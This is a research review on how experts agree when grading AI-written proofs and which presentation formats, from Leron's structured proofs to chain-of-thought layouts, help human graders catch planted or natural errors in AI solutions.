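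Comparative judgement does without marks. Judges look at two scripts at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives each script a quality score q, so that

P(A beats B) = exp(q<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(q<sub>A</sub>) + exp(q<sub>B</sub>)]

Two scripts with equal scores each win half the time, and a script that is one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time.

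Davies, Alcock and Jones used this method on 175 explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof, each up to 40 words long. Twenty-nine mathematicians made 1,941 choices at a median of 10.6 seconds per choice, or roughly two minutes of judging per explanation. When the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, the groups' scales typically correlated at 0.68. The correlation was 0.39 for ten judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16, so the mathematicians were probably responding to more than the quality of the prose.

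Mathematicians can agree even more closely than this. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of the same proposition and agreed extremely closely about which ones explained it best.

Agreement between scales built from many people's choices is usually higher than agreement between two individuals. The method also produces only a ranking, and the better of two answers may still be wrong. A researcher could use it to learn which of two layouts graders consider clearer, but it is a poor way to find an injected error, since a judge can prefer one script without checking every step of either.

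### Expert grades for AI-written proofs

Several research groups have measured how well experts agree about AI-written or deliberately altered proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built 48 solutions to six olympiad problems by inserting errors that should lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded them. The percentages in brackets are the agreement expected if two graders picked every score at random with equal probability.

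| | Scale | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% (50%) | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% (34%) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 58% (12.5%) | 85% (34%) |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3 | 56.2% (25%) | 89.6% (62.5%) |

IMProofBench has the highest agreement within one point, but its scale has only four scores, which makes such agreement easier to reach. On the eight-point scale, experts' scores were usually close but often not identical, even though Ospanov and colleagues had deliberately placed the errors to match the marking scheme. If a study counts only answers marked 7 as correct, some of these one-point differences become opposite verdicts.

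Schmitt and colleagues also asked their graders yes-or-no questions about each solution. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two graders may have classified the same fault differently. Still, in localisation experiments that use natural errors, an expert's account of what went wrong may be less reliable than the expert's verdict. Injected errors avoid most of this problem, because the experimenter knows what was changed.

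Percent agreement has the same weakness as percent correct when nearly all the items are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether individual comments in peer reviews were correct. Two experts agreed on 85.8% of 908 comments. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.28:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

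Chance agreement, calculated backwards from these figures, was about 80%. Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for chance differently, is 0.82 for the same data, so kappa alone may understate agreement. In the Open Proof Corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct. If the same share is correct among the proofs with two judges, chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.80.

As AI systems improve, more of their proofs will be correct and this problem will grow. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, nine of the best system's ten solutions were marked correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

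Experts seem to disagree more about research-level proofs. First Proof's first round had no formal grading, and the organisers afterwards found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second round, they recruited 30 expert referees and assigned two or three to each of 39 solutions.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned these solutions into a test for AI graders by removing all the solutions from one error-prone system, then every other solution on which the referees disagreed. That left 16. Since each system had supplied nine or ten solutions, the referees must have disagreed about 13 or 14 of the 29 or 30 that remained after the first cut. Some of these disagreements may have been slight, because the referees had four possible ratings. Removing the disputed solutions makes the reference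 verdicts more reliable but also excludes the cases that are hardest to judge. A format that does well on the remaining 16 may not help with those.

Expert grading is also slow. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

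### False steps and missing steps

Two graders may disagree because a step is false and only one of them noticed. They may also disagree because a step is missing and only one of them thinks the writer was entitled to leave it out. In that case, both may understand the proof perfectly and still reach different verdicts.

In the Open Proof Corpus, a coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The judges had already helped write guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, and these were revised after a pilot. The guidelines probably settled many disputes about gaps before the main grading began. The mathematicians in the 2013 calculus study had not agreed on such guidelines, and most of those who accepted the argument still accepted it after hearing the objection.

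Grading policies can treat the same gap in a proof very differently. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out one policy for olympiad solutions and another for research-level solutions. Under the olympiad policy, leaving out a nontrivial argument that the proof needs is a substantial fault, even if the intended strategy is clear. Under the research-level policy, the same omission is minor if the writer states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has found no reason why the route fails.

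Suppose a solution claims that a lemma follows by induction but omits the induction, which is hard to carry out. The olympiad grader rejects the solution at once, while the research grader accepts it unless someone shows that the induction fails. The research grader's policy makes sense for experts who can fill in the details, but it will lead to more false acceptances for the same effort because a missing argument is hard to refute.

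Abouzaid and colleagues gave First Proof's referees a test for doubtful cases. A fault was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. Otherwise it was major. The test is useful because it replaces a vague question about seriousness with one about whether more checking is needed. Referees still disagreed in some cases, since they can differ in how confident they are that a fix will work.

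*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a third round in which thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. This accounts for the time a referee loses on a wrong proof. With separate scores, two referees who disagree only about the writing no longer appear to disagree about the mathematics.

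Clearer writing can reduce disagreements about false steps. If the writer says what each step relies on, both graders are more likely to test that step, and the one who finds the fault can easily show it to the other. But clear writing doesn't guarantee that either grader will check the steps, and it doesn't determine how much a writer may omit. The graders have to agree on that themselves, preferably before they start.

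A writer can still fill a particular gap by supplying the missing argument, though this makes the text longer. The graders can then test the step instead of arguing about whether it was necessary. An AI with no valid argument for the step may supply a false one, but even that gives a careful grader something to refute.

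## Which ways of laying out reasoning lower the reader's effort?

Most experiments on the layout of written reasoning come from education, where many researchers work from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. The theory is based on the difference between long-term memory, which can store enormous amounts, and working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about and can handle only a few new items at a time. Someone who knows a pattern well can treat it as a single item, which eases this limit. For example, a beginner faced with 3x + 5 = 20 has to keep track of every symbol and rule, while someone who remembers school algebra sees one familiar kind of equation.

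Cognitive load theory distinguishes two kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the subject itself and depends on how many unfamiliar things the reader has to consider together. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help the reader understand, such as hunting for the part of a diagram that a sentence refers to. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, describes students who solve a probability problem by copying an earlier solution and changing the numbers. They may get the right answer, but they understand the principle no better.

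When a grader checks a step, finding the statements it depends on and remembering earlier results are mostly extraneous load, so a better layout should reduce both. Testing the step is mostly intrinsic load, and layout can help only by showing the reader exactly what to test.

Most of the research measured learning or comprehension, and most of the texts contained no mistakes. It is therefore a hypothesis that the same layouts help people find errors, and trials with AI-written solutions have begun to test it. The hypothesis is more plausible for layouts that reduce searching than for layouts that help the reader remember, because a grader doesn't need to remember a solution after grading it.

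### The layout of worked examples

The closest equivalent in education to an AI's justification is a worked example, which Atkinson, Derry and colleagues describe as a problem and a procedure for solving it, usually step by step. Beginners tend to learn more from studying these examples than from attempting the same problems themselves.

In geometry, however, early worked examples were disappointing. According to Roodenrys et al. (2012), Tarmizi and Sweller found a likely reason in 1988. The diagram and solution were separate, so a student who read that an angle was 70° had to find it on the diagram, remember it, and then find their place in the text again. Students who saw the solution written into the diagram outperformed those who saw the two separately. Psychologists call this the split-attention effect.

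Readers have to look back and forth between a word problem and its solution, even when there is no diagram. In the altered cookie solution, putting the words "16 people" beside the division by 12 would make the mismatch obvious. Having software copy those words from the question would be safer than having the model paraphrase them, because a model that misread the question may repeat the mistake in its paraphrase.

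A subgoal label is a short heading describing what a group of steps achieves. The psychologist Richard Catrambone tested such labels in statistics examples where the solution used a series of multiplications and additions to find an average. Some students saw a label identifying the result of that series as a total. They did better than the other students on new problems that required finding the total in a different way, presumably because they had learned what the steps were for.

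A label could help a grader by giving them something to compare the steps with. In the frog problem, labels would split the AI's long sum into "the five animals" (50 + 50 + 50 + 60 + 30 = 240) and "the container" (20). The grader could then count the animals and see that none was missing. But a hurried grader might read the labels and skip the sums.

Related information can be placed together without being repeated. In *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), Chandler and Sweller found that students learned about blood flow through the heart better from a labelled diagram alone than from the same diagram with sentences that repeated its content. This is called the redundancy effect: readers spend effort on the extra text and on working out whether it adds anything, so the usual advice is to cut it.

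That advice needs care when the reader is looking for mistakes, because two statements of the same quantity can contradict each other, and a contradiction is often easy to spot. Suppose a solution to the frog problem includes the sentence "the snake is 10 pounds heavier than the 50-pound frog" and then uses 40 pounds for the snake. Cutting the sentence as redundant would also remove the evidence of the error. A sentence that only turns an equation into words, however, probably wastes a grader's time.

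Help that beginners need can hinder people who know the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In *Learning geometry problem solving by studying worked examples*, Bokosmaty, Sweller and Kalyuga (2015) ran two experiments in which students solved problems without guidance, saw the steps of the solution, or saw the steps with the theorem that justified each one. Students who already knew the theorems did best with the steps alone, while those who had not yet fully learned them did best when they saw the theorems too.

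An expert grader's needs differ slightly from an expert student's. Reading the name of a familiar theorem takes the grader a moment, but it shows which theorem the writer relied on. Inglis and Alcock pointed out that a reader needs to know this to reject a step because its justification is bad. Putting the name in brackets at the end of the line, where an expert can skip it, seems a reasonable compromise.

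### Learning from solutions with mistakes in them

Some researchers have given students solutions with deliberate mistakes, hoping that finding and correcting them would deepen the students' understanding. These experiments come closest to what a grader does, but most scored students on later problems rather than on the mistakes they found.

In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007), Große and Renkl taught university students to solve probability problems. Some students studied only correct solutions, while others studied a mix of correct and incorrect ones, with or without the mistakes highlighted. On new kinds of problems, students who started with good knowledge of probability did better after studying the mix, while those who started with little did better after studying only correct solutions. Highlighting helped the weaker students, who gained little when they had to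 find the mistakes themselves.

A second experiment showed the same split between stronger and weaker students. Students given incorrect solutions also wrote some useful new kinds of explanation, but far fewer that appealed to the principles of probability. If graders are meant to learn while they grade, this is a concern, because looking for faults may leave them less room to think about principles. The result on highlighting matters more for the verdict itself, because it suggests that a grader with modest knowledge may be able to understand a mistake that someone points out, even if that grader would not have found it alone.

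Later results are mixed. Tsovaltzi et al. (2009) argued that students need help learning from wrong solutions because they are not used to it, and planned to study such solutions with help built in. *To Err Is Human, to Explain and Correct Is Divine* reports a trial with more than 100 students in each condition. Students who worked through interactive examples with mistakes did better on a delayed test than students who solved problems and got feedback. But the comparison group did not study correct worked examples, so the benefit may have come from studying solutions rather than from the mistakes in them. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* reports that adding faulty examples to an online tutor did not help undergraduates practising fractions.

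Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, measured error detection directly. They assigned 128 novice students to study example programs with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules for writing code, while a semantic error leaves the code well formed but makes it do the wrong thing. The students found and corrected the syntactic errors fairly accurately but rarely noticed the semantic ones.

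The semantic errors were also more complex, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an error's type from that of its difficulty. The pattern still fits the altered cookie solution, in which the faulty line looks tidy. A neat layout makes errors of form easy to spot, but readers can still miss a semantic error unless the layout also puts the faulty step next to whatever contradicts it.

### Leron's top-down proofs

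In 1983, the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed "structured proofs", which are written from the top down. The first level gives the main idea, the next shows how to carry it out, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels, the writer may explain the choices behind the argument.

His example is a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the true counterpart of the false argument about remainder 1 that Inglis and Alcock showed their readers. A conventional version of the proof introduces the number M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3 with no explanation of where it comes from. Leron's version goes as follows.

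- **Level 1.** Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, p₁ to pₙ, where p₁ is 3. Construct a number M that none of them divides, but which has a prime factor leaving remainder 3. That factor is a prime missing from the list, which is a contradiction.
- **Between levels.** The obvious choice, 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1, is not divisible by any prime on the list, but it may have no prime factor of the required kind. Adding 3 instead of 1 solves that problem but makes M divisible by 3. Leaving 3 out of the product solves this one too.
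- **Level 2.** Show that the final M has both properties. For the second, note that if all its prime factors left remainder 1, M would leave remainder 1 as well, but it leaves 3.
- **Level 3.** Show that a product of numbers leaving remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1.

The layout suits most of Weber's mathematicians, who looked at the structure of an argument before its details. A reader can see from Level 1 that the two properties would prove the theorem, and then check whether M has them. Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove the merits of his method. Later writers on mathematics education still recommended it, and at least one described its benefit as established.

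*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on 300 third- and fourth-year mathematics students from 50 leading American departments. Each student read one of two proofs online, either Leron's or a calculus proof that a certain equation has no solution except zero. Students were randomly assigned a conventional or a structured version, then answered questions without going back to the proof. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly, with the two questions about reasons in the calculus proof averaged.

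| | Conventional | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| *Calculus proof* | | |
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% |
| Identify the reasons for claims | 85% | 84% |
| Transfer the method to another problem | 61% | 53% |
| Apply the ideas to a diagram | 69% | 78% |
| *Leron's proof about primes* | | |
| Choose the better summary | 67% | 74% |
| Identify how a claim was used | 54% | 40% |
| Transfer the method to another problem | 45% | 38% |
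| Apply the ideas to an example | 91% | 63% |

Only the differences for the calculus proof summary and the primes example were statistically significant. The first barely reached significance and, with nine questions in all, could easily be chance. The large drop on the primes example is more worrying. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the conventional proof reads like a recipe once M is chosen, while the structured version spreads the same steps across its levels.

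The questions about reasons were the closest to what a grader does when checking, and there was no sign that the structured layout helped students answer them. However, the students answered from memory, while a grader can look back at the text. That may make a scattered argument less of a problem, though looking back still takes time.

Interviews help explain the result. Fuller and colleagues watched six students read both structured proofs, after a pilot with twelve others. Five of the six and nine of the twelve complained that the proofs jumped around. One drew arrows from the claims in Level 1 to their proofs in Level 2, because he had forgotten the claims by the time he reached their support. This is another case of split attention, caused here by the layout. The summaries also helped less when the method was unfamiliar. One student said he could make sense of Level 1 of the primes proof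 only after reading Level 2.

In the online trial, students who first read a description of how structured proofs work liked the format more than students who had not read the description, but they did no better on the questions. Students who read structured proofs also did not feel that they understood more. A grader's preference for a layout is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

### Lamport's numbered steps

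The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also writes proofs in a hierarchy, but he puts the proof of each step directly beneath it, indented, so the reader does not have to look for it on another level. Every step has a number, and its proof names the facts it uses. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, demonstrates this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The claim is that if a function f has a positive derivative f′ throughout an interval, then f is increasing there. In slightly simplified form, the rewritten proof runs:

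1. Take any points a and b in the interval with a < b. It is enough to show that f(b) > f(a). *Reason: the definition of an increasing function.*
2. For some x between a and b, f′(x) = [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a). *Reason: step 1, the fact that f is differentiable, and the Mean Value Theorem.*
3. f′(x) > 0 for every x between a and b. *Reason: the hypothesis and step 1.*
4. [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a) > 0. *Reason: steps 2 and 3.*
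5. The claim follows. *Reason: b − a is positive by step 1, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), which is enough by step 1.*

Spivak's version begins by choosing two points and ends with f(b) > f(a), but never explains why this proves the claim. A mathematician fills in the explanation without noticing, but a first-year student may fail to. Lamport requires the last step of every proof to be the statement being proved, so the writer cannot leave out the connection.

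Even the rewritten proof leaves out a condition, because the Mean Value Theorem applies only to continuous functions and step 2 does not mention continuity. Lamport finds the gap by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" at every line. The step is valid because differentiable functions are always continuous, a theorem that Spivak proves 36 pages earlier. Lamport then splits step 2 into three smaller steps, one of which cites that theorem. A writer who names the facts behind a step may still miss some, but the reader can compare the named facts with what the theorem requires.

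The first structured version of Spivak's proof took about 40% more vertical space than the original. Lamport argues that the extra length does little harm, because a reader can follow the numbered steps and skip the reasons, or open the reasons one at a time on a screen. He also limits which steps a proof may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 can use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, which may depend on an assumption made only inside step 2. A reader who wants to know where a fact came from therefore has fewer steps to search.

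The evidence for these proofs is mostly Lamport's own experience of more than twenty years. He recalls using the method to find an error in a well-known topology textbook. A mathematician who tried to do the same failed at first, then thought he had found the error while typing up his proof for Lamport to read. The story is encouraging, but it is about people writing proofs, who have to supply every reason themselves. Someone reading a finished proof can accept the reasons without testing them.

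Referees disagreed about one of Lamport's long, detailed proofs. One found the style tedious and complained that it did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising steps. Another thought it might be the only way to present a long proof readably and in enough detail to ensure it was correct. Both recommended a short description of the main idea, which Lamport now suggests placing before the proof of any step that needs one. The first referee's complaint matters for AI-written proofs like those in First Proof, which were most detailed where the argument was routine. Numbering every line the same way would make the level of detail in such a proof look more even than it is.

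### A premise hidden in a floor

Even a much simpler answer can omit a premise. Someone asks an AI for the area, in square feet, of a floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The AI answers that the floor is 60 inches by 120 inches, which is "7,200 square inches, or 600 square feet". The first area is right. The second comes from dividing by 12, a conversion the answer doesn't state. A square foot is 12 by 12 inches, or 144 square inches, so the correct answer is 50 square feet.

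The writer can lay out the last step in several ways:

| Last step | What it shows the reader |
|---|---|
| "..., or 600 square feet." | Only the result |
| "Step 4. The area is 600 square feet." | The result, as a claim of its own |
| "Convert to square feet: 600." | That there was a conversion |
| "7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet." | The divisor |
| "7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet, because a foot is 12 inches." | A true fact that does not justify the step |
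| "7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet, because a square foot is 12 square inches." | The false premise |

Breaking the paragraph into numbered steps separates each claim from its neighbours and lets the grader refer to it, but it doesn't expose the error, because the grader still has to work out how 7,200 became 600. A subgoal label narrows the search to the conversion. A top-down summary, "find the area in square inches, then convert it", would be correct despite the error, so a grader who stopped there would accept the answer.

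Showing the division helps more, because the grader no longer has to reconstruct it. But 12 is a familiar number in problems about feet and inches, so a grader could easily accept it. Adding that a foot is 12 inches may even make this more likely, because a grader who checks that the fact is true, but not whether it applies, will be reassured.

Only the last version states the premise that the calculation needs, which is that a square foot is 12 square inches. If that were true, the answer would be right, so the grader only has to check the premise. The writer should therefore state the exact fact that makes a step follow, with its units, where the step uses it. This rule is stricter than "show your steps" or "give a reason". A grader who doesn't know how many square inches make a square foot can draw a square and count, which is easier than finding an error without knowing where to look.

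### Explaining the proof or training the reader

A commentary can also supply missing reasons. Lara Alcock, a mathematics educator at Loughborough University, designed e-Proofs, which show a proof on a series of screens. Each screen greys out some lines and marks others with boxes and arrows, while a short recording explains the reasoning. The design follows standard advice from research on multimedia learning, such as dividing information between sight and hearing. In a survey, 38 students responded favorably, giving an average rating of 25.5 out of 32.

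Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, compared an e-Proof, which adds commentary to a written proof, with the same proof on paper. They randomly assigned 21 students to the e-Proof and 28 to the paper version, gave both groups 15 minutes, and tested them immediately and again two weeks later. The groups did about equally well on the immediate test, but by the second test the e-Proof group had lost 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the paper group.

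The lack of an immediate benefit would matter to a grader, even though poor retention would not. To investigate it, Roy and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read four proofs, two on a plain screen and two as e-Proofs. The students spent the most time on much the same lines in both formats, so the arrows and boxes did little to redirect their attention. Psychologists take longer pauses of the gaze as a sign of greater mental effort. The students' pauses averaged 301 milliseconds on the plain proofs and 287 milliseconds on the e-Proofs when the recording was off.

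Roy and colleagues suggest that the commentary made students rely less on their own thinking. Alternatively, students reading with the recording off may have had less left to work out because they had already heard its explanation of the line. Less effort is welcome if a grader already understands the reasoning, but dangerous if they have merely accepted someone else's account of it, especially when that account comes from the same AI as the answer.

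A teacher can change how people read a text instead of changing the text itself. Interest in this goes back to a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, in which students read chapters on mechanics and then solved problems. Those who solved 82% of the problems had explained more of the text to themselves than those who solved 46%. Renkl (1999) similarly notes in *Learning mathematics from worked-out examples* that only learners who actively process worked examples gain much from them. Such comparisons don't show whether explaining causes the success or able students simply explain more.

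In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis answered that question for proofs by randomly assigning students to training. In their first experiment, 38 mathematics undergraduates spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught them to identify the key idea in each line and explain it using earlier lines or their own knowledge. Another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. All 76 then studied a proof of Leron's theorem about primes, commented on it aloud line by line, and took a test with the proof still in front of them.

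The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, and the untrained students scored 14.2. The difference is 0.95 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 83% of the untrained ones if scores follow a normal curve. The trained students also gave about twice as many explanations, 11.5 compared with 5.8. In particular, they supplied 6.0 reasons that the proof did not state, such as definitions and theorems, while the untrained students supplied 3.2.

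A second experiment recorded the eye movements of 28 students reading in silence. The trained students paused longer on the text and moved between lines more often than those who had done the history reading, without taking significantly longer overall. This brought their reading closer to that of the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's recordings. The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures, with 107 students and a 15-minute booklet. The benefit was smaller there, at 0.41 standard deviations, but it was still 0.35 when the students read a different proof 20 days later.

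Training readers has a practical advantage over structured proofs and e-Proofs, because nobody has to rewrite each text. Hodds and colleagues suspect that students often miss logical errors because they do not read thoroughly, and that better reading habits would help. But they tested how well students understood proofs and did not test whether students could reject a false one. Explaining a step to oneself could even mislead a grader, who may invent a plausible reason for an unjustified step. A trained reader of the paragraph about the floor should ask how 7,200 square inches became 600 square feet, but could answer "because there are 12 inches in a foot" and still miss the error.

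## Which formats help people find errors in AI-written solutions?

Several research groups have shown people AI-written solutions in different formats and recorded which errors they caught. Readers of plain text found the fewest errors in one trial and the most in another. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what counted as plain text and how many of the solutions were wrong.

### Text, code and graphs

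Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four formats. Plain text was a series of paragraphs. Stepped text broke the same reasoning into short blocks, which students moved through with buttons. In the code-like version, each step was a line that calculated a variable. The graph showed quantities as boxes and the operations between them as arrows. The last three formats also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers in a panel beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

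The tiled-floor problem that Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate their formats shows how a graph might help. In a graph of the problem, boxes for 60 inches and 120 inches lead to a box for 7,200 square inches, and an arrow leads from that box to the area in square feet. If the arrow stands for dividing by 12, the reader can see the faulty operation without searching a paragraph for it, but may still think 12 is the right number.

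| | Accuracy | Localisation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three alternatives did significantly better than plain text on accuracy and localisation. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

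Each student judged ten solutions, nine of them wrong, so answering "incorrect" every time would have beaten the average in every group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but they wanted each student to see all nine kinds of error and thought adding nine correct solutions would make the session too tiring.

The imbalance matters because a format could raise accuracy just by making students more willing to flag solutions. Suppose their d′ stays at 1.5. A student who catches 72% of errors also flags 18% of correct solutions. If the student becomes more willing to flag and catches 87% of errors, false alarms rise to 35%. When 90% of the solutions are wrong, this change raises accuracy from 73% to 85%, almost the whole gap between plain text and the graph. When 10% are wrong, it lowers accuracy from 81% to 67%.

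Students probably did see more of the errors with the graph than with plain text, since localisation rose by 19 points, more than accuracy did. If they had mainly been flagging solutions on a vague suspicion, they would have had to guess which of four to seven steps was wrong, and would usually have missed. The trial gives little information about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution.

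The published statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues print the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for their overall tests of accuracy, localisation and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages are within seven seconds of each other while individual times vary by about 40 seconds. The comparisons of each format with plain text have separate figures, and those for stepped text only just reach significance (p = 0.047 for accuracy and p = 0.045 for localisation).

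Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single kind of error, but they take the generally higher scores as a sign that the benefit extends across kinds of error. Each student saw only one example of each kind, which leaves about 31 judgements per format for each kind, so even a 12-point difference would be hard to detect.

Even if the gains are real, it is hard to tell what produced them, because the alternative formats shared several features. The summary of the problem may explain much of the improvement. The errors were in the steps, so the summary presumably still showed the right numbers, and students could check each step against it. A model's own summary might be less reliable.

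### Plans and sub-questions

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 students. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, which covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. Two of the formats were a direct answer and an ordinary chain of thought. A third showed several chains of thought and the answer most of them reached. In the other three, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, split the problem into sub-questions, or filled in a general template for that type of problem.

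Of 140 problems, Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 that the model solved correctly in every format. They then planted single errors in some of the solutions. For the error-finding task, each student checked one problem in all six formats, in random order, and only some versions contained an error.

| | Wrong solutions flagged | Right step named | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
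| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The formats differed most clearly in how well they helped students locate errors. Students who picked a step in a wrong solution picked the right one 95.5% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought, compared with 57% when the model wrote a plan first. Those percentages exclude students who missed the error or could not say where it was. Counting every wrong solution, students picked the right step in 21 of 24 cases with the chain of thought and 12 of 24 with the plan. Sub-questions did nearly as well as the chain of thought, so not every kind of added structure makes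 errors much harder to locate.

A plan may make errors harder to locate because the same error can appear in both the plan and the working. If the plan contains a false premise, the steps built on it will also look wrong, and a reader may name one of those steps instead. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation. The prompts also produced texts that differed in wording, length and detail, so the plan may not have caused the difficulty.

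Students noticed errors almost equally well in every format. Calculated from the counts, d′ was 2.9 for direct answers and 2.8 for the chain of thought, although a direct answer gives the reader much less to check. This is probably because students saw the same problem six times. After two or three versions, a student may know the answer and be able to spot a solution that departs from it, an advantage that a grader who sees a single solution lacks.

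Lim and colleagues also emphasise false alarms, which were 7.7% (2 of 26) for the chain of thought and 20.8% (5 of 24) for sub-questions. If both formats had the same false-alarm rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The counts include students who chose "I cannot determine", so some false alarms were only expressions of doubt.

### Self-contained steps and longer answers

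Repeating the information each step needs can save readers from looking back. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested this on GSM8K problems. Each step had a goal, the premises it relied on and a partial result, and readers could click on a statement to highlight everything it depended on. The design follows much of the advice from cognitive load theory.

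Eighty people recruited online each judged four solutions by the model Llama 3.3, two correct and two with errors the model had made itself. Readers of the structured solutions judged 62% correctly on average, and readers of an ordinary chain of thought judged 68%. The difference is not significant, but based on the standard errors, the true effect of the structured format is between a loss of about 17 points and a gain of about 5, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for these readers and problems.

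Some of Schröppel's other figures are more worrying. Only 13 of the 37 people who read structured solutions ever caught an error, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. Schröppel did not test this difference, but a simple calculation puts it just short of significance. Since each person saw two wrong solutions, the structured group can have caught at most 35% of the errors. The other group must have caught at least 36%, because its average was 68% and it could not have scored above 100% on the correct solutions. Feedback from people who caught an error led the model to a correct answer 36% of the time in the structured group and 60% in the other, which is also not a significant difference.

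The model wrote separate answers for each format, so the two groups read different solutions, and the structured group may have faced errors that were harder to see. The structured answers were about three times as long, although part of the extra length was markup that readers did not see. Schröppel suggests that the length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues looked at answer length more directly. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. GPT-5 supplied an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question. For seven questions, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged. GPT-5's answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long.

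| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Right answers flagged | 29% | 19% | 21% |

Friedman and colleagues have too little data to support their suggestion of a possible "sweet spot" at medium length. Their seven wrong answers are spread over three lengths, which leaves two or three in each group, so one unusually easy question could produce the whole effect. They also did not write short, medium and long answers to the same question, so differences between questions could look like effects of length.

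The low scores are more informative than the differences between them. In every wrong answer, the conclusion conflicted with the analysis above it, yet people missed the conflict about half the time at medium length and more often at the other two lengths. With short answers, they were no more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. Some participants noticed what one called "a switch at the end". Others may have found the analysis sound and accepted the conclusion without checking that it matched. Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion to make such conflicts easier to notice, but they did not test that layout.

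### Highlighted facts

Colour can also connect a solution to the question. In highlighted chain of thought, the model repeats the question, marks the facts it selects as important, and marks them again where the solution uses them. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps people check answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions.

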